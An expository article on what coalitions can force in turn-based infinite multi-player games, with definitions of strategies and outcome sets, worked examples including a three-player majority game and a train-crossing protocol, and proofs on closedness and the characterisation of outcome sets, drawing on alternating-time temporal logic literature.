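# What a coalition can force in an infinite game with several players: strategies, plays and outcome sets

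## The definitions: games, strategies and outcome sets

In an infinite game on a graph, the players move a token from state to state forever, producing an infinite path called a play. Some of the players may form a coalition and decide in advance how each of them will move in every situation. These plans are their strategies. Many plays usually remain possible, because the other players can still move as they like. The set of these remaining plays is the outcome set of the coalition's strategies. If every play in the outcome set has some property, such as reaching a certain state, then the coalition can force that property.

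Computer scientists use such games to model systems that run forever and share control with an environment. Logicians use them to give an exact meaning to sentences of the form "these players can ensure this, whatever the others do".

Games of this kind go back at least to work by Büchi and Landweber in 1969. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman built them into a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, in *Alternating-time temporal logic* (1997). Older temporal logics could express only that something holds for all plays from a state or for some play. Alternating-time temporal logic has a quantifier for each coalition, and the two older quantifiers are its extreme cases. Their 2002 journal article of the same title gave the logic its final form. The models changed along the way, as Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby explain in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity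 of ATL*. At first a player's move was a set of states, and the token went to the one state that all the chosen sets had in common. In the later models moves are numbers, and a table gives the next state for each combination of moves. Enqvist and Goranko (2022) add in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* that Pauly independently developed coalition logic, a closely related logic that deals with a single step of a game.

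### The game

The simplest setting is the turn-based game with perfect information. One player moves at a time, and everybody knows the current state and the path that led to it. Such a game has four parts:

- a finite, non-empty set N of players;
- a non-empty set Q of states;
- a function own from Q to N, which gives each state an owner;
- a set R of moves, that is, of pairs of states (q, q′), with at least one such pair for every state q.

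When the token is at q, the owner of q picks a successor of q, a state q′ with (q, q′) in R. The condition on R rules out dead ends, so every finite path can be extended. A game that ends, such as chess, fits the definition if each final state is given a single move, a loop back to itself. The definition includes no payoffs, because what a coalition can force does not depend on what the players want.

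A play is an infinite sequence of states λ = q₀ q₁ q₂ … in which each state is a successor of the one before. The state at position k, counting from 0, is λ[k], and the finite path from q₀ to λ[k] is λ[0, k]. A history is a non-empty finite path. Plays(q) is the set of plays that start at q.

Take two players and three states. State a belongs to player 1, who moves from there to b or to c. State b belongs to player 2, who either stays at b or moves on to c. State c belongs to player 1 as well, but its only move is a loop. The plays from a are then easy to list:

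- π₀ = a c c c …
- π₁ = a b c c c …
- π₂ = a b b c c c …

and so on. The play πₙ visits b exactly n times before it settles at c. One more play, π∞ = a b b b …, never reaches c at all.

### Strategies

Let Histᵢ be the set of histories whose last state belongs to player i. A strategy for player i is a function

σᵢ : Histᵢ → Q, where σᵢ(h) is always a successor of the last state of h.

A player's strategy picks the next state after every history that ends in one of that player's states. The choice may depend on the whole history, so in the small game player 2 can plan to leave b on the third visit but not on the first or second.

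The function needs a value for every history in Histᵢ, even those the strategy rules out. If player 2 plans to leave b at once, the history a b b will never occur, but the strategy still has a value there. These unused values do no harm, but they make strategies much more numerous than their effects on the play. From a, a strategy of player 2 amounts to an infinite list of decisions to stay or go. There are uncountably many such lists, but only the position of the first "go" affects the play.

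This form of strategy, which maps a history to a successor, comes from graph games and is still common. *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013) uses it for two players. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) uses it to study equilibria with any finite number of players, on a graph where every vertex has an owner and at least one outgoing edge. *Introduction* (Fijalkow, 2026), the opening chapter of a book on infinite games, presents the definitions of game graphs and strategies as shared by almost all the later chapters.

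Brice fixes a starting vertex and considers only histories from there, while Alur and colleagues define a strategy on all non-empty finite sequences of states, including those that are not paths. This difference does not affect outcome sets, because whether a play from q follows a strategy depends only on the strategy's values on the histories along that play. A larger difference is that strategies in Alur and colleagues return a move instead of a state, which is necessary when players choose simultaneously.

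A joint strategy σ_C for a coalition C consists of one strategy σᵢ for each member i of C. Each state has a single owner, so two members never move at the same history, and Brice therefore treats a joint strategy as one function. For most purposes, the coalition is like a single player who owns all its members' states, at least when no player has hidden information.

### Outcome sets

A play λ agrees with σ_C if, for every position k at which the owner i of λ[k] is a member of C,

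λ[k+1] = σᵢ(λ[0, k]).

Whenever it is a member's turn, in other words, the play goes where that member's strategy sends it. There is no condition at the states of players outside C. The outcome set collects the plays that pass this test:

out(q, σ_C) = { λ ∈ Plays(q) : λ agrees with σ_C }.

Enqvist and Goranko define the same set differently. They extend σ_C in every possible way to a joint strategy for all the players, and collect the single play that each extension produces. Every such play agrees with σ_C. Conversely, every play λ that agrees with σ_C is produced by an extension in which each outsider's strategy follows λ as long as the history is an initial part of λ, and picks anything elsewhere. These strategies are well defined because the initial parts of λ all have different lengths.

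The argument works only if the outsiders' strategies can depend on the whole history. If player 2 had to make the same move at every visit to b, no strategy would produce π₂. The definition through agreement does not need this assumption, because it lets the outsiders move freely at every step, whether or not they follow a strategy.

The two extreme cases are the empty coalition and the coalition N of all players. The empty coalition has exactly one joint strategy, the one with no components. Every play agrees with it, so out(q, σ_∅) = Plays(q). A joint strategy for N allows exactly one play from q, because the owner of each state reached has a strategy that fixes the next state. (Brice reserves the word "outcome" for this one play, whereas Alur and colleagues use it for the members of any outcome set.) Every play from q results from some joint strategy for N, because the players can agree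 to follow it. Goranko and Jamroga (2012), in *State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games*, list both facts among the basic properties of coalition power.

For the three-state game the outcome sets from a are as follows.

| Coalition | Outcome sets of its joint strategies |
|---|---|
| nobody | {π₀, π₁, π₂, …, π∞} |
| player 1 | {π₀} and {π₁, π₂, π₃, …, π∞} |
| player 2 | {π₀, π∞} and {π₀, πₙ} for n = 1, 2, 3, … |
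| both players | {π∞} and {πₙ} for n = 0, 1, 2, … |

No strategy of player 2 rules out π₀, because the token never reaches b in that play. Player 1 can either settle the play immediately or leave the decision to player 2.

No outcome set is empty, because the game has no dead ends. When a coalition gains members and the old members keep their strategies, its outcome set shrinks or stays the same. If two coalitions C and D have no common member, a play agrees with their combined strategies if and only if it agrees with both σ_C and σ_D, so the combined outcome set is the intersection of out(q, σ_C) and out(q, σ_D). For example, if player 1 moves to b and player 2 leaves at the third visit, their outcome sets are {π₁, π₂, …, π∞} and {π₀, π₃}, and the intersection is {π₃}, which contains only the resulting play. With simultaneous moves, the combined outcome set is still contained in the intersection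 but may be smaller.

### What "can force" means

The phrase "what a coalition can force" has at least three uses in the literature. Sometimes it refers to the outcome set of one particular joint strategy. Alur and colleagues write this way when they introduce out(q, σ_C) as the plays that the players enforce by following their strategies.

It can also refer to the family of all outcome sets that the coalition has at its disposal, one for each joint strategy:

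Exact(q, C) = { out(q, σ_C) : σ_C is a joint strategy for C }.

Goranko and Jamroga build their models of infinite play on families of this kind. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) call the members of the corresponding family for single-step games "actual powers" in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*.

The widest use admits every set of plays that has some outcome set inside it:

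Force(q, C) = { W ⊆ Plays(q) : out(q, σ_C) ⊆ W for some joint strategy σ_C }.

Alur and colleagues define "enforce" this way in their formal definition, a page after the looser wording. Chen and colleagues use the term "alpha powers" for the one-step case. From here on, "C can force W from q" means that W belongs to Force(q, C).

The choice of definition matters even in the small game. Let W be the set of plays that reach c, that is, every play from a except π∞. Player 2 can force W, for example by leaving b at the first visit, which leaves only π₀ and π₁. But W is not an outcome set of player 2, since those all have exactly two members, and it appears nowhere else in the table. Most goals in games are of this sort, such as "reach c" or "never enter b", and a coalition that meets such a goal seldom leaves open every play that would have met it. The wide definition is therefore better for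 describing what a coalition can achieve, while the exact family better records what its choices leave to others.

It follows directly that every coalition can force Plays(q), that no coalition can force the empty set, and that a coalition that can force W can force every larger set of plays from q. *Beyond Ability* (2026) lists the one-step versions of these properties as safety, liveness and outcome monotonicity. A coalition that can force two sets separately may be unable to force their intersection. For example, player 2 can force {π₀, π₁} and can force {π₀, π₂}, but these require different strategies, and no strategy of player 2 forces {π₀}. A coalition that can force the union of two sets may also be unable to force either set, as player 2 can force {π₀, π₁} but neither {π₀} nor {π₁}.

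The order of the quantifiers is part of the definition. Written out, C can force W from q if

there is a σ_C such that, for every λ in out(q, σ_C), λ ∈ W.

The coalition fixes one joint strategy first, and that strategy has to work against everything the other players might do. *Beyond Ability* uses the same order of quantifiers for a single step, with "for some joint strategy of the coalition" before "for all joint strategies of the other players". A strategy is a function of the history, so the coalition still reacts to what it sees, but how it reacts is fixed in advance.

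Swapping the quantifiers gives the weaker condition that for every joint strategy of the others, C has some joint strategy that brings the play into W. C can now choose its joint strategy in response to theirs, but in the three-state game this gains nothing. Suppose player 2 has an answer to each of player 1's two strategies. Then W contains π₀ and some play through b. A single strategy of player 2 allows exactly those two plays, so that strategy forces the play into W. In a simultaneous-move game, by contrast, C may be able to bring the play into W only because it knows the others' strategy.

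### Avoiding a set of plays

Alur and colleagues define "avoid" as well as "enforce". A coalition C can avoid W from q if it has a joint strategy σ_C such that no play in out(q, σ_C) is in W. This is the same as forcing the complement of W, the set of plays from q that are not in W.

A player who cannot force a set may not be able to avoid it either, and a player may be able both to force a set and to avoid it. Player 1 can force {π₀} by moving to c and avoid it by moving to b, while Player 2 can do neither.

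If C can force W, then the remaining players cannot avoid W. Otherwise, C could use a joint strategy that forces W while the others used one that avoids it. Together these strategies would produce exactly one play, which would have to lie both inside and outside W. W is determined if the converse holds, meaning that C can force W whenever the others cannot avoid it. Whether this is true depends on the game and on W.

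### A few logical symbols

Temporal logic has short names for the most common sets of plays. Let p be a property that each state either has or lacks, such as "the token is at c". Then a play λ satisfies

- X p ("next p") if λ[1] has p;
- G p ("always p") if λ[k] has p for every k ≥ 0;
- F p ("eventually p") if λ[k] has p for at least one k ≥ 0.

Position 0 counts for G and F, so a play that starts at c satisfies "eventually c". Alur and colleagues write the three operators as a circle, a box and a diamond; the letters are common in later work. Operators can also be combined. For example, G F p holds of a play if, at every position, p holds there or at some later position, which means that p holds infinitely often.

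If φ describes plays, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, read "coalition C can ensure φ", is true at q when C can force from q the set of plays that satisfy φ. The operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ is called the coalition quantifier. If C is empty, the formula means that all plays from q satisfy φ, and if C contains every player, it means that at least one does. These two cases are the two quantifiers of the older logics.

Here c means "the token is at c" and ¬c is its negation. At state a, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X c is true and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X c is false, because only player 1 chooses the first step. Both ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F c and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F c are true, because either player alone can bring the token to c. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬c and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G ¬c are false because neither player alone can keep the token away from c, but ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ¬c is true because of π∞.

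Coalition formulas can also be nested. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F c means that at every moment of every play, player 2 can ensure that the token eventually reaches c. This formula is true at a, but ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F c is false there because player 2 may never use this ability, in which case the play is π∞.

The formula Cφ abbreviates ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩¬φ, which means that the coalition C cannot force φ to be false. At a, 2X c is true because player 2 cannot stop player 1 from moving straight to c.

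## Three players, where any two can force what none can force alone

In the three-state game, the only coalition with more than one member contained everybody and so had no opponents. With a third player, there are coalitions whose members have to cooperate and still face somebody outside. Five states are enough:

- s belongs to player 1, who moves to a or to b;
- a belongs to player 2, who moves to w or to l;
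- b belongs to player 3, who also moves to w or to l;
- w and l have only loops.

Player 1 owns w and l, though the owner does not matter because nobody has a choice there. The token reaches w or l after two steps and stays there forever, so there are four plays from s, each identified by its first three states. Thus saw stands for s a w w w …, and the other three plays are sal, sbw and sbl.

### The outcome sets of all eight coalitions

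You can easily find an outcome set by drawing the game as a graph and deleting the moves that the coalition's members decide against. If player 1 decides on a, the arrow from s to b disappears, and the paths that remain are saw and sal. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (Adams, Cassim and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy as such a reduced graph, in which only moves from the coalition's own positions may be missing. A strategy in this sense may leave a member several moves at one position, and it cannot depend on the history. In the present game the history is of no use, because only one path leads from s to a and only one to b.

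| Coalition | Joint strategies | Outcome sets | Sets it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | {saw, sal, sbw, sbl} | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | {saw, sal}, {sbw, sbl} | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | {saw, sbw, sbl}, {sal, sbw, sbl} | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | {saw, sal, sbw}, {saw, sal, sbl} | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | {saw}, {sal}, {sbw, sbl} | 13 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | {sbw}, {sbl}, {saw, sal} | 13 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | {saw, sbw}, {saw, sbl}, {sal, sbw}, {sal, sbl} | 9 |
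| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 | {saw}, {sal}, {sbw}, {sbl} | 15 |

The second column counts only what the strategies prescribe after histories that begin at s. The last column refers to the 16 subsets of the four plays, including the empty set. Player 2, for example, can force three of these subsets: its two outcome sets and the set of all four plays.

### Who can force w

Let W = {saw, sbw} be the set of plays that reach w. Players 1 and 2 can force W with a joint strategy whose outcome set is {saw}, and players 1 and 3 can force it with one whose outcome set is {sbw}. Players 2 and 3 cannot influence the first step, but if both plan to move to w, their outcome set is W, so they can force it too.

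No single player can force W. Each of player 1's outcome sets contains a play that ends at l, player 2 cannot rule out sbl, and player 3 cannot rule out sal. In temporal logic notation, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F w, ⟨⟨1, 3⟩⟩F w and ⟨⟨2, 3⟩⟩F w are true at s, while ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F w, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F w and ⟨⟨3⟩⟩F w are false.

The same is true of l, so each pair can force both W and its complement. *Beyond Ability* calls this full control, and proves that if a coalition has full control of a set, its opponents have full inability, meaning they can force neither the set nor its complement. Each single player is the opponent of a pair, so the single players' inability also follows from the pairs' control.

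*A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly 2001) has nearly the same game, but with three final results instead of two. Pauly calls a player who alone determines the next state a local dictator. Player 1 is the local dictator at s, player 2 at a, and player 3 at b. But a majority controls the final result, because any two players can force whatever all three could bring about together. Over w and l, coalitions have the same powers as in a majority vote among the three players, although only two players choose in any one play.

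This equality fails when the goal concerns the whole play. For example, players 1 and 2 can make the token pass through a, but players 2 and 3 cannot. Either pair that includes player 1 can force every set that players 2 and 3 can force, plus four more.

Adams and colleagues describe another three-player game that any two players can win together but no player can win alone. Whoever makes the last move wins, and a coalition wins if one of its members does. The first player chooses between a path that ends with a move by the second player and one that ends with a move by the third. Nobody else has any choice. The second and third players can force a win together only because every play is a win for one of them, and even the empty coalition can force the set of all plays. Pairs can win here because the goal grows with the coalition. In the game with w and l, the goal is the same for everyone,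 and players 2 and 3 must both plan the right move to achieve it.

### Different joint strategies with the same outcome set

Players 1 and 2 have four joint strategies but only three outcome sets. If player 1 moves to b, the token never reaches a, so player 2's choice there has no effect, and the two joint strategies in which player 1 moves to b have the same outcome set, {sbw, sbl}. For the same reason, the eight joint strategies of all three players produce only four plays, each from two strategies. The joint strategies of players 2 and 3 all have different outcome sets, since player 1 may send the token to either of their states.

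In any turn-based game, two joint strategies σ_C and τ_C have the same outcome set from q if and only if they prescribe the same move after every history that begins some play in out(q, σ_C) and ends at a state where a member of C moves.

Suppose σ_C and τ_C differ after such a history h. Then some play in out(q, σ_C) begins with h and continues as σ_C prescribes. This play does not agree with τ_C, so the outcome sets differ.

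Now suppose that σ_C and τ_C prescribe the same move after every history that extends to a play in out(q, σ_C). Then every play in out(q, σ_C) also agrees with τ_C. Conversely, suppose that a play agrees with τ_C but departs from σ_C, and let h be the part before the first departure. Since there are no dead ends, h extends to a play in out(q, σ_C), so σ_C and τ_C prescribe the same move after h. The play therefore departs from τ_C as well, which contradicts the assumption that it agrees with τ_C.

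### How the members' powers combine

**The intersection identity.** In a turn-based game, the outcome set of a joint strategy is the intersection of its members' outcome sets:

out(q, σ_C) = ⋂ out(q, σᵢ), taken over all i in C.

For the empty coalition, the right-hand side means Plays(q).

*Proof.* Every position has exactly one owner, so a play agrees with σ_C if and only if it agrees with each member's strategy. ∎

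Suppose player 1 moves to b, player 2 plans w and player 3 plans l. Their outcome sets are {sbw, sbl}, {saw, sbw, sbl} and {saw, sal, sbl}, and the only play in all three is sbl. The rows for the three single players thus determine the rest of the table.

**Superadditivity.** If C and D are disjoint coalitions such that C can force U and D can force V, then C ∪ D can force U ∩ V.

*Proof.* Let σ_C force U and let σ_D force V. Because no player belongs to both coalitions, the two joint strategies combine into one for C ∪ D. Every play that agrees with the combined strategy agrees with both parts, so it lies in U and in V. ∎

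This argument does not depend on turn-taking, and Goranko and Jamroga state the corresponding property for outcome sets of infinite plays in simultaneous-move games. In the table, player 2 can force {saw, sbw, sbl} and player 3 can force {saw, sal, sbw}. The intersection of these sets is W. Neither player can force W alone, but each can rule out one of the two plays outside W.

The coalitions must not overlap. Players 1 and 2 can force {saw}, and players 1 and 3 can force {sbw}, but all three together cannot force the empty intersection of these sets, since player 1 would have to move to both a and b at once.

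The converse also holds in a turn-based game. Any set that C ∪ D can force is the intersection of a set that C can force and a set that D can force. Suppose the combined strategy of σ_C and σ_D forces Z. Then C can force Z ∪ out(q, σ_C), and D can force Z ∪ out(q, σ_D). By the intersection identity, the intersection of these two sets is Z. For example, players 2 and 3 can each force three sets, and the nine possible intersections are all different, which explains the 9 in the table.

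**Monotonicity in the coalition.** If every member of C also belongs to D, then D can force every set that C can force.

*Proof.* Let σ_C force U, and let the additional members use any strategies at all. The outcome set can only shrink, so it remains inside U. ∎

*Beyond Ability* derives the one-step version from superadditivity instead. The additional members can always force the set of all outcomes, and its intersection with U is U.

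In the table, player 1 can force every set that contains {saw, sal} or {sbw, sbl}. When player 2 joins, the pair can force these seven sets and six more. However, an outcome set of player 1 need not be an outcome set of the pair. For instance, {saw, sal} is an outcome set of player 1 but not of players 1 and 2, because player 2's strategy fixes a move at a.

Superadditivity also explains why players can so often force more together than any of them can alone. Suppose that for each set all the players can force together, some player could also force it alone. Then for any two different plays λ and μ, some player could force {λ} and some player could force {μ}. These must be the same player, as otherwise the two of them could force the empty set. So one player could force every play. Similarly, Pauly states that in one-step games, unless one player is a dictator, some coalition can achieve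 more than its members can individually.

### Two players in place of two coalitions

To work out what a coalition C can force, we can treat C as one player and its opponents as another. Alur and colleagues call these players the protagonist, who chooses for all members of C, and the antagonist, who chooses for everyone else. If C consists of players 2 and 3, the protagonist owns a and b, and the antagonist owns s. The states and moves stay the same.

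A strategy for the protagonist assigns a successor to every history that ends at a member's state. A joint strategy for C contains the same information, grouped by which member owns the state. The protagonist's strategies and C's joint strategies therefore correspond one to one, and corresponding strategies have the same outcome set, so the protagonist can force exactly what C can force.

Perfect information is essential here. Player 3 sees the whole history, so at b player 3 can use everything that a single player controlling the coalition would know. If player 2 had seen something that player 3 had not, that single player might be able to force more than the coalition.

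The antagonist represents the worst case. The players outside C may have no interest in working together, but the coalition's strategy has to succeed even if they do. In the last column of the table, the numbers for a coalition and its opponents always add up to 16, for example 7 for player 1 and 9 for players 2 and 3. This is because, for every set of plays in this game, either the coalition can force the set or its opponents can force the complement. Not every infinite game has this property.

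*Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) treats coalitions the same way in simultaneous-move games, where a joint strategy is a single function that specifies an action for every member after each history. In the paper's bidding games, however, a coalition cannot always merge its members' resources along with their choices. In each round the players bid for the right to move the token, and the highest bidder moves it and pays the bid in equal shares to the other players.

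In one example, player 1 has 3 coins and needs to win one of two auctions against players 2 and 3, who have 8 coins between them. If players 2 and 3 have 4 coins each, player 2 can win the first auction by bidding 4. Player 1 then has 5 coins and player 3 has 6, so player 3 can win the second. But if player 2 starts with all 8 coins, player 1 can win. A single player may choose all the coalition's bids, but the state of the game still has to record each member's budget.

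### Whether the members will cooperate

A single player who owns s and a can carry out a plan alone, but players 1 and 2 need an agreement. The definition of forcing does not require that they would want to make one or would keep it.

Suppose that players 1 and 3 want the token to reach w and that player 2 wants it to reach l. Players 1 and 2 can still force w, but only if player 2 acts against its own interest. Once player 1 has moved to a, player 2 decides alone, and player 1 has no later choice. Player 1 would do better to move to b and rely on player 3. The outcome sets don't show this, since the rows for the two pairs are mirror images.

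To predict what the players will do, we need to know their preferences. A common tool is the Nash equilibrium, a joint strategy for all players from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Even in equilibrium, players 1 and 3 may fail to get what they could force together. Suppose player 1 plans to move to a, and players 2 and 3 both plan to move to l. Player 1 gains nothing by switching to b, where player 3 would move to l. Player 3 gains nothing by changing plans, because the token never reaches b. This is a Nash equilibrium that ends at l, although players 1 and 3 could secure w by changing their strategies together.

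Brice studies a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history. Player 3's plan doesn't meet this condition, because at b player 3 would rather move to w. The only play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce here is sbw.

Pauly acknowledges that his logic expresses what coalitions can achieve but not what they want. He suggests adding preferences and studying the core, which contains the results that no coalition can replace with something all its members prefer. If w and l are the only results and nobody is indifferent, the core contains only the result the majority prefers.

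With three results, as in Pauly's version of the game, the core may be empty. Call the results x, y and z, and let the players rank them as follows, from best to worst:

- player 1: x, y, z;
- player 2: y, z, x;
- player 3: z, x, y.

Any pair can force any result. If the players agree on x, players 2 and 3 can force z, which they both prefer. From z, players 1 and 2 would switch to y, and from y, players 1 and 3 would switch back to x. This cycle is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

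## A train and a gate controller: outcome sets with infinitely many plays

In the three-player game, the token stopped moving after two steps, so every outcome set was finite. In a system that keeps running, the same choices recur, and a single strategy can allow infinitely many plays. Alur and colleagues use a protocol for a train at a railroad crossing as a small example of such a system. It has two players, the train and the gate controller, and four states.

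| State | Situation | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | train outside the gate | train | stay (q₀) or request entry (q₁) |
| q₁ | train outside, request made | controller | grant (q₂), deny (q₀) or delay (q₁) |
| q₂ | train outside, with permission | train | enter (q₃) or give up the permission (q₀) |
| q₃ | train in the gate | controller | keep the gate closed (q₃) or reopen it to new requests (q₀) |

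Here q₀ to q₃ are names of particular states, not positions in a play.

### Three outcome sets from q₀

If the controller denies every request, the token never reaches q₂ or q₃, and the outcome set contains exactly the plays through q₀ and q₁ in which q₀ comes immediately after every q₁.

This outcome set is uncountable. Each time the token is at q₀, the train either stays or makes a request. If we write 0 for staying and 1 for a request, every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s describes a different play. Löwe and Plebanek (2011), in *Basic set-theoretic techniques in logic*, use a similar coding for games in which two players take turns naming natural numbers. They show that every strategy in such a game allows as many plays as there are real numbers.

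At the crossing, this is not true of every strategy, because a player may stop getting turns. If the controller delays every request instead of denying it, the train never gets another turn after its first request. The outcome set is then countable. It consists of the play q₀ q₀ q₀ … and, for each n ≥ 1, the play that visits q₀ n times and then stays at q₁ forever.

Now suppose the train always requests entry and always enters when it has permission. Its outcome set contains the plays in which q₁ follows every q₀ and q₃ follows every q₂. The controller still chooses at q₁ and q₃, so the set includes

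- q₀ q₁ q₁ q₁ …
- q₀ q₁ q₀ q₁ …
- q₀ q₁ q₂ q₃ q₃ q₃ …

and uncountably many others. The train gets into the gate in only one of these three plays, so its strategy does not force entry.

If the train always requests and the controller always denies, the only play in both outcome sets is q₀ q₁ q₀ q₁ ….

### Outcome sets as trees

We can draw an outcome set as a tree whose paths from the root are the histories that begin some outcome. For the controller who always denies, the first four levels look like this:

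```
q₀
├─ q₀
│  ├─ q₀
│  │  ├─ q₀ …
│  │  └─ q₁ …
│  └─ q₁
│     └─ q₀ …
└─ q₁
   └─ q₀
      ├─ q₀ …
      └─ q₁ …
```

Alur and colleagues obtain this tree by unwinding the game from its starting state and cutting off the subtrees that the strategies rule out. At q₁ the controller's strategy keeps one of three branches. At q₀ both branches remain, because the train may take either.

Grigorieff (2012), in *Borel Determinacy*, treats a strategy itself as a tree of this kind, with exactly one continuation at each of the player's turns and every continuation at each of the opponent's. Grigorieff also allows non-deterministic strategies, which keep one or more continuations at each of the player's turns. The reduced graphs of Adams and colleagues are non-deterministic strategies without memory.

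Every outcome is an infinite branch of the tree, but it is less obvious that every infinite branch is an outcome. A branch is a play whose prefixes each begin some outcome, and different prefixes might begin different outcomes. If the controller always delays, for example, every prefix of q₀ q₀ q₀ … also begins an outcome in which the train makes a request later, so removing q₀ q₀ q₀ … from the outcome set would not change the tree.

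### Outcome sets are closed

A set X of plays from q is closed if a play from q belongs to X whenever each of its finite prefixes is also a prefix of some play in X. The term comes from topology. In *Borel Determinacy*, Buffard, Levrel and Mayo (2024) define a basic open set as the set of all plays that pass through a given position, and a closed set is the complement of a union of such sets. The lecture notes *Unbeatable Strategies* prove, for sequences of natural numbers, that the infinite branches of any tree form a closed set and that every closed set is the set of infinite branches of some tree.

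**Closedness.** Every outcome set out(q, σ_C) is closed.

*Proof.* Let λ be a play from q whose prefixes all begin plays in out(q, σ_C). Take any position k at which the owner i of λ[k] belongs to C. Some outcome μ begins with λ[0, k+1]. Since μ agrees with σ_C, we have μ[k+1] = σᵢ(μ[0, k]). But λ and μ are the same up to position k+1, so λ[k+1] = σᵢ(λ[0, k]). This is true at every such position, so λ agrees with σ_C. ∎

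The proof works because a play that departs from a strategy does so at some particular step, and no outcome of that strategy begins with the play's prefix up to and including that step.

Outcome sets are not always fusion-closed in the usual sense, although Alur and colleagues say that they are "fusion-closed" and therefore induce a tree. Fusion closure usually means that when two plays in a set visit the same state, the set also contains the play that follows one of them up to that state and the other from there on. Suppose the controller denies the first request and grants all later ones. Then some outcome begins q₀ q₁ q₀ q₁ q₂. If we join its beginning up to the first q₁ to its continuation after the second, we get a play that begins q₀ q₁ q₂, which is not an outcome. We can recover the outcome set from the tree because the set is closed in the topological sense.

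It also gives a time bound for goals of the form "eventually p". If every state has finitely many successors and every play in out(q, σ_C) reaches a state with p, then there is a number N such that all of these plays reach such a state within N steps.

To see why, note that the histories that begin an outcome and have not yet reached p form a tree in which each node has finitely many children. If there were infinitely many such histories, the tree would have an infinite branch, by König's lemma. Every prefix of this branch begins an outcome, so the branch is an outcome because the outcome set is closed, and it never reaches p. This contradicts the assumption. So there are only finitely many such histories, and the longest gives the bound. *Unbeatable Strategies* sets a similar argument as an exercise.

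### Which sets of plays are outcome sets

Closedness is one of three conditions that together describe outcome sets exactly. If s is a successor of the last state of a history h, we write hs for the history formed by appending s to h.

**Characterisation.** In a turn-based game, a set X of plays from q is an outcome set of the coalition C if and only if

- X is non-empty;
- X is closed;
- X branches correctly: for every history h that begins a play in X, if a member of C owns the last state of h, then hs begins a play in X for exactly one successor s, and if an outsider owns it, then hs begins a play in X for every successor s.

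*Proof.* Suppose first that X = out(q, σ_C). It is non-empty because there are no dead ends, and we have just seen that it is closed. Let h be a finite prefix of a play in X. If a member of C moves after h, every outcome that begins with h continues with the state that the member's strategy prescribes. If an outsider moves, the play can continue with any successor s of the last state of h, and we can extend hs to an outcome by following σ_C whenever a member moves.

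Conversely, suppose that X meets the three conditions. If h begins a play in X and ends at a state of a member i, let σᵢ(h) be the one successor that X allows. After all other histories, let σᵢ choose any successor. Every play in X agrees with σ_C by construction. Now let λ be any play in out(q, σ_C). Its first state q begins a play in X, since X is non-empty. If λ[0, k] begins a play in X, then so does λ[0, k+1]: at a member's state λ moves to the one successor that X allows, and at an outsider's state X allows them all. By induction, every prefix of λ begins a play in X. Since X is closed, it contains λ. ∎

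None of the conditions is redundant. The empty set is closed, and it branches correctly because it has no histories, but it is not an outcome set. The set of all plays from q₀ is non-empty and closed, but it is not an outcome set of the controller because it allows three moves at q₁.

Removing the play q₀ q₀ q₀ … from the outcome set of the controller who always delays shows why closedness is needed. The remaining set is non-empty and branches correctly, but the train eventually makes a request in every play it contains, which no strategy of the controller can force.

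A coalition can force W from q if and only if W contains a set that meets the three conditions. W itself need not be closed. For example, the set of plays that eventually enter the gate is not closed, because every prefix of q₀ q₀ q₀ … begins such a play, but q₀ q₀ q₀ … itself never enters the gate.

### Computing what a coalition can force

There are usually far too many strategies to try them one by one. For goals of the form "eventually p" and "always p", it is enough to work with sets of states. Alur and colleagues use an operator Pre for this. Given a coalition C and a set S of states, Pre(C, S) is the set of states from which C can ensure that the next state is in S. In a turn-based game, it contains

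- the states of members of C that have at least one successor in S;
- the states of outsiders whose successors are all in S.

Laroussinie and colleagues note that in control theory these are the "controllable predecessors" of S.

To find the states from which the train can force its entry, we start with {q₃}, where the train is already in the gate, and repeatedly add states from which the train can ensure that the next state is in the set.

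1. Pre(train, {q₃}) = {q₂}. At q₂ the train can enter, but q₀ has no move to q₃, and at q₁ and q₃ the controller can send the token elsewhere. The set grows to {q₂, q₃}.
2. Pre(train, {q₂, q₃}) = {q₂}. The controller can still refuse at q₁, and q₀ leads only to q₀ and q₁. Nothing new joins, so the calculation stops.

The train can therefore force entry only from q₂ and q₃.

For the controller's goal of keeping the train out forever, we start with the states where the train is outside, {q₀, q₁, q₂}, and remove those from which the controller cannot ensure that the next state is in the set.

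1. Pre(controller, {q₀, q₁, q₂}) = {q₀, q₁, q₃}. State q₂ is missing because the train can enter from there. We remove it, and {q₀, q₁} remains. (State q₃ was never in the set.)
2. Pre(controller, {q₀, q₁}) = {q₀, q₁, q₃}, which contains both remaining states, so the calculation stops.

The controller can keep the train out exactly from q₀ and q₁. The same two procedures give the results for the other coalitions.

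| Coalition | Can force "eventually in the gate" from | Can force "always outside the gate" from |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | q₃ | no state |
| train | q₂, q₃ | q₀, q₁, q₂ |
| controller | q₃ | q₀, q₁ |
| both | all four states | q₀, q₁, q₂ |

Alur and colleagues express several of these facts as formulas that hold at every state. One of them is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out),

where "out" is true at q₀, q₁ and q₂, and "grant" is true at q₂. It means that whenever the train is outside without permission, the controller can keep it outside forever. Other formulas on their list say that the controller can never force a train that is outside to enter, and that it can send a train in the gate out again in one step.

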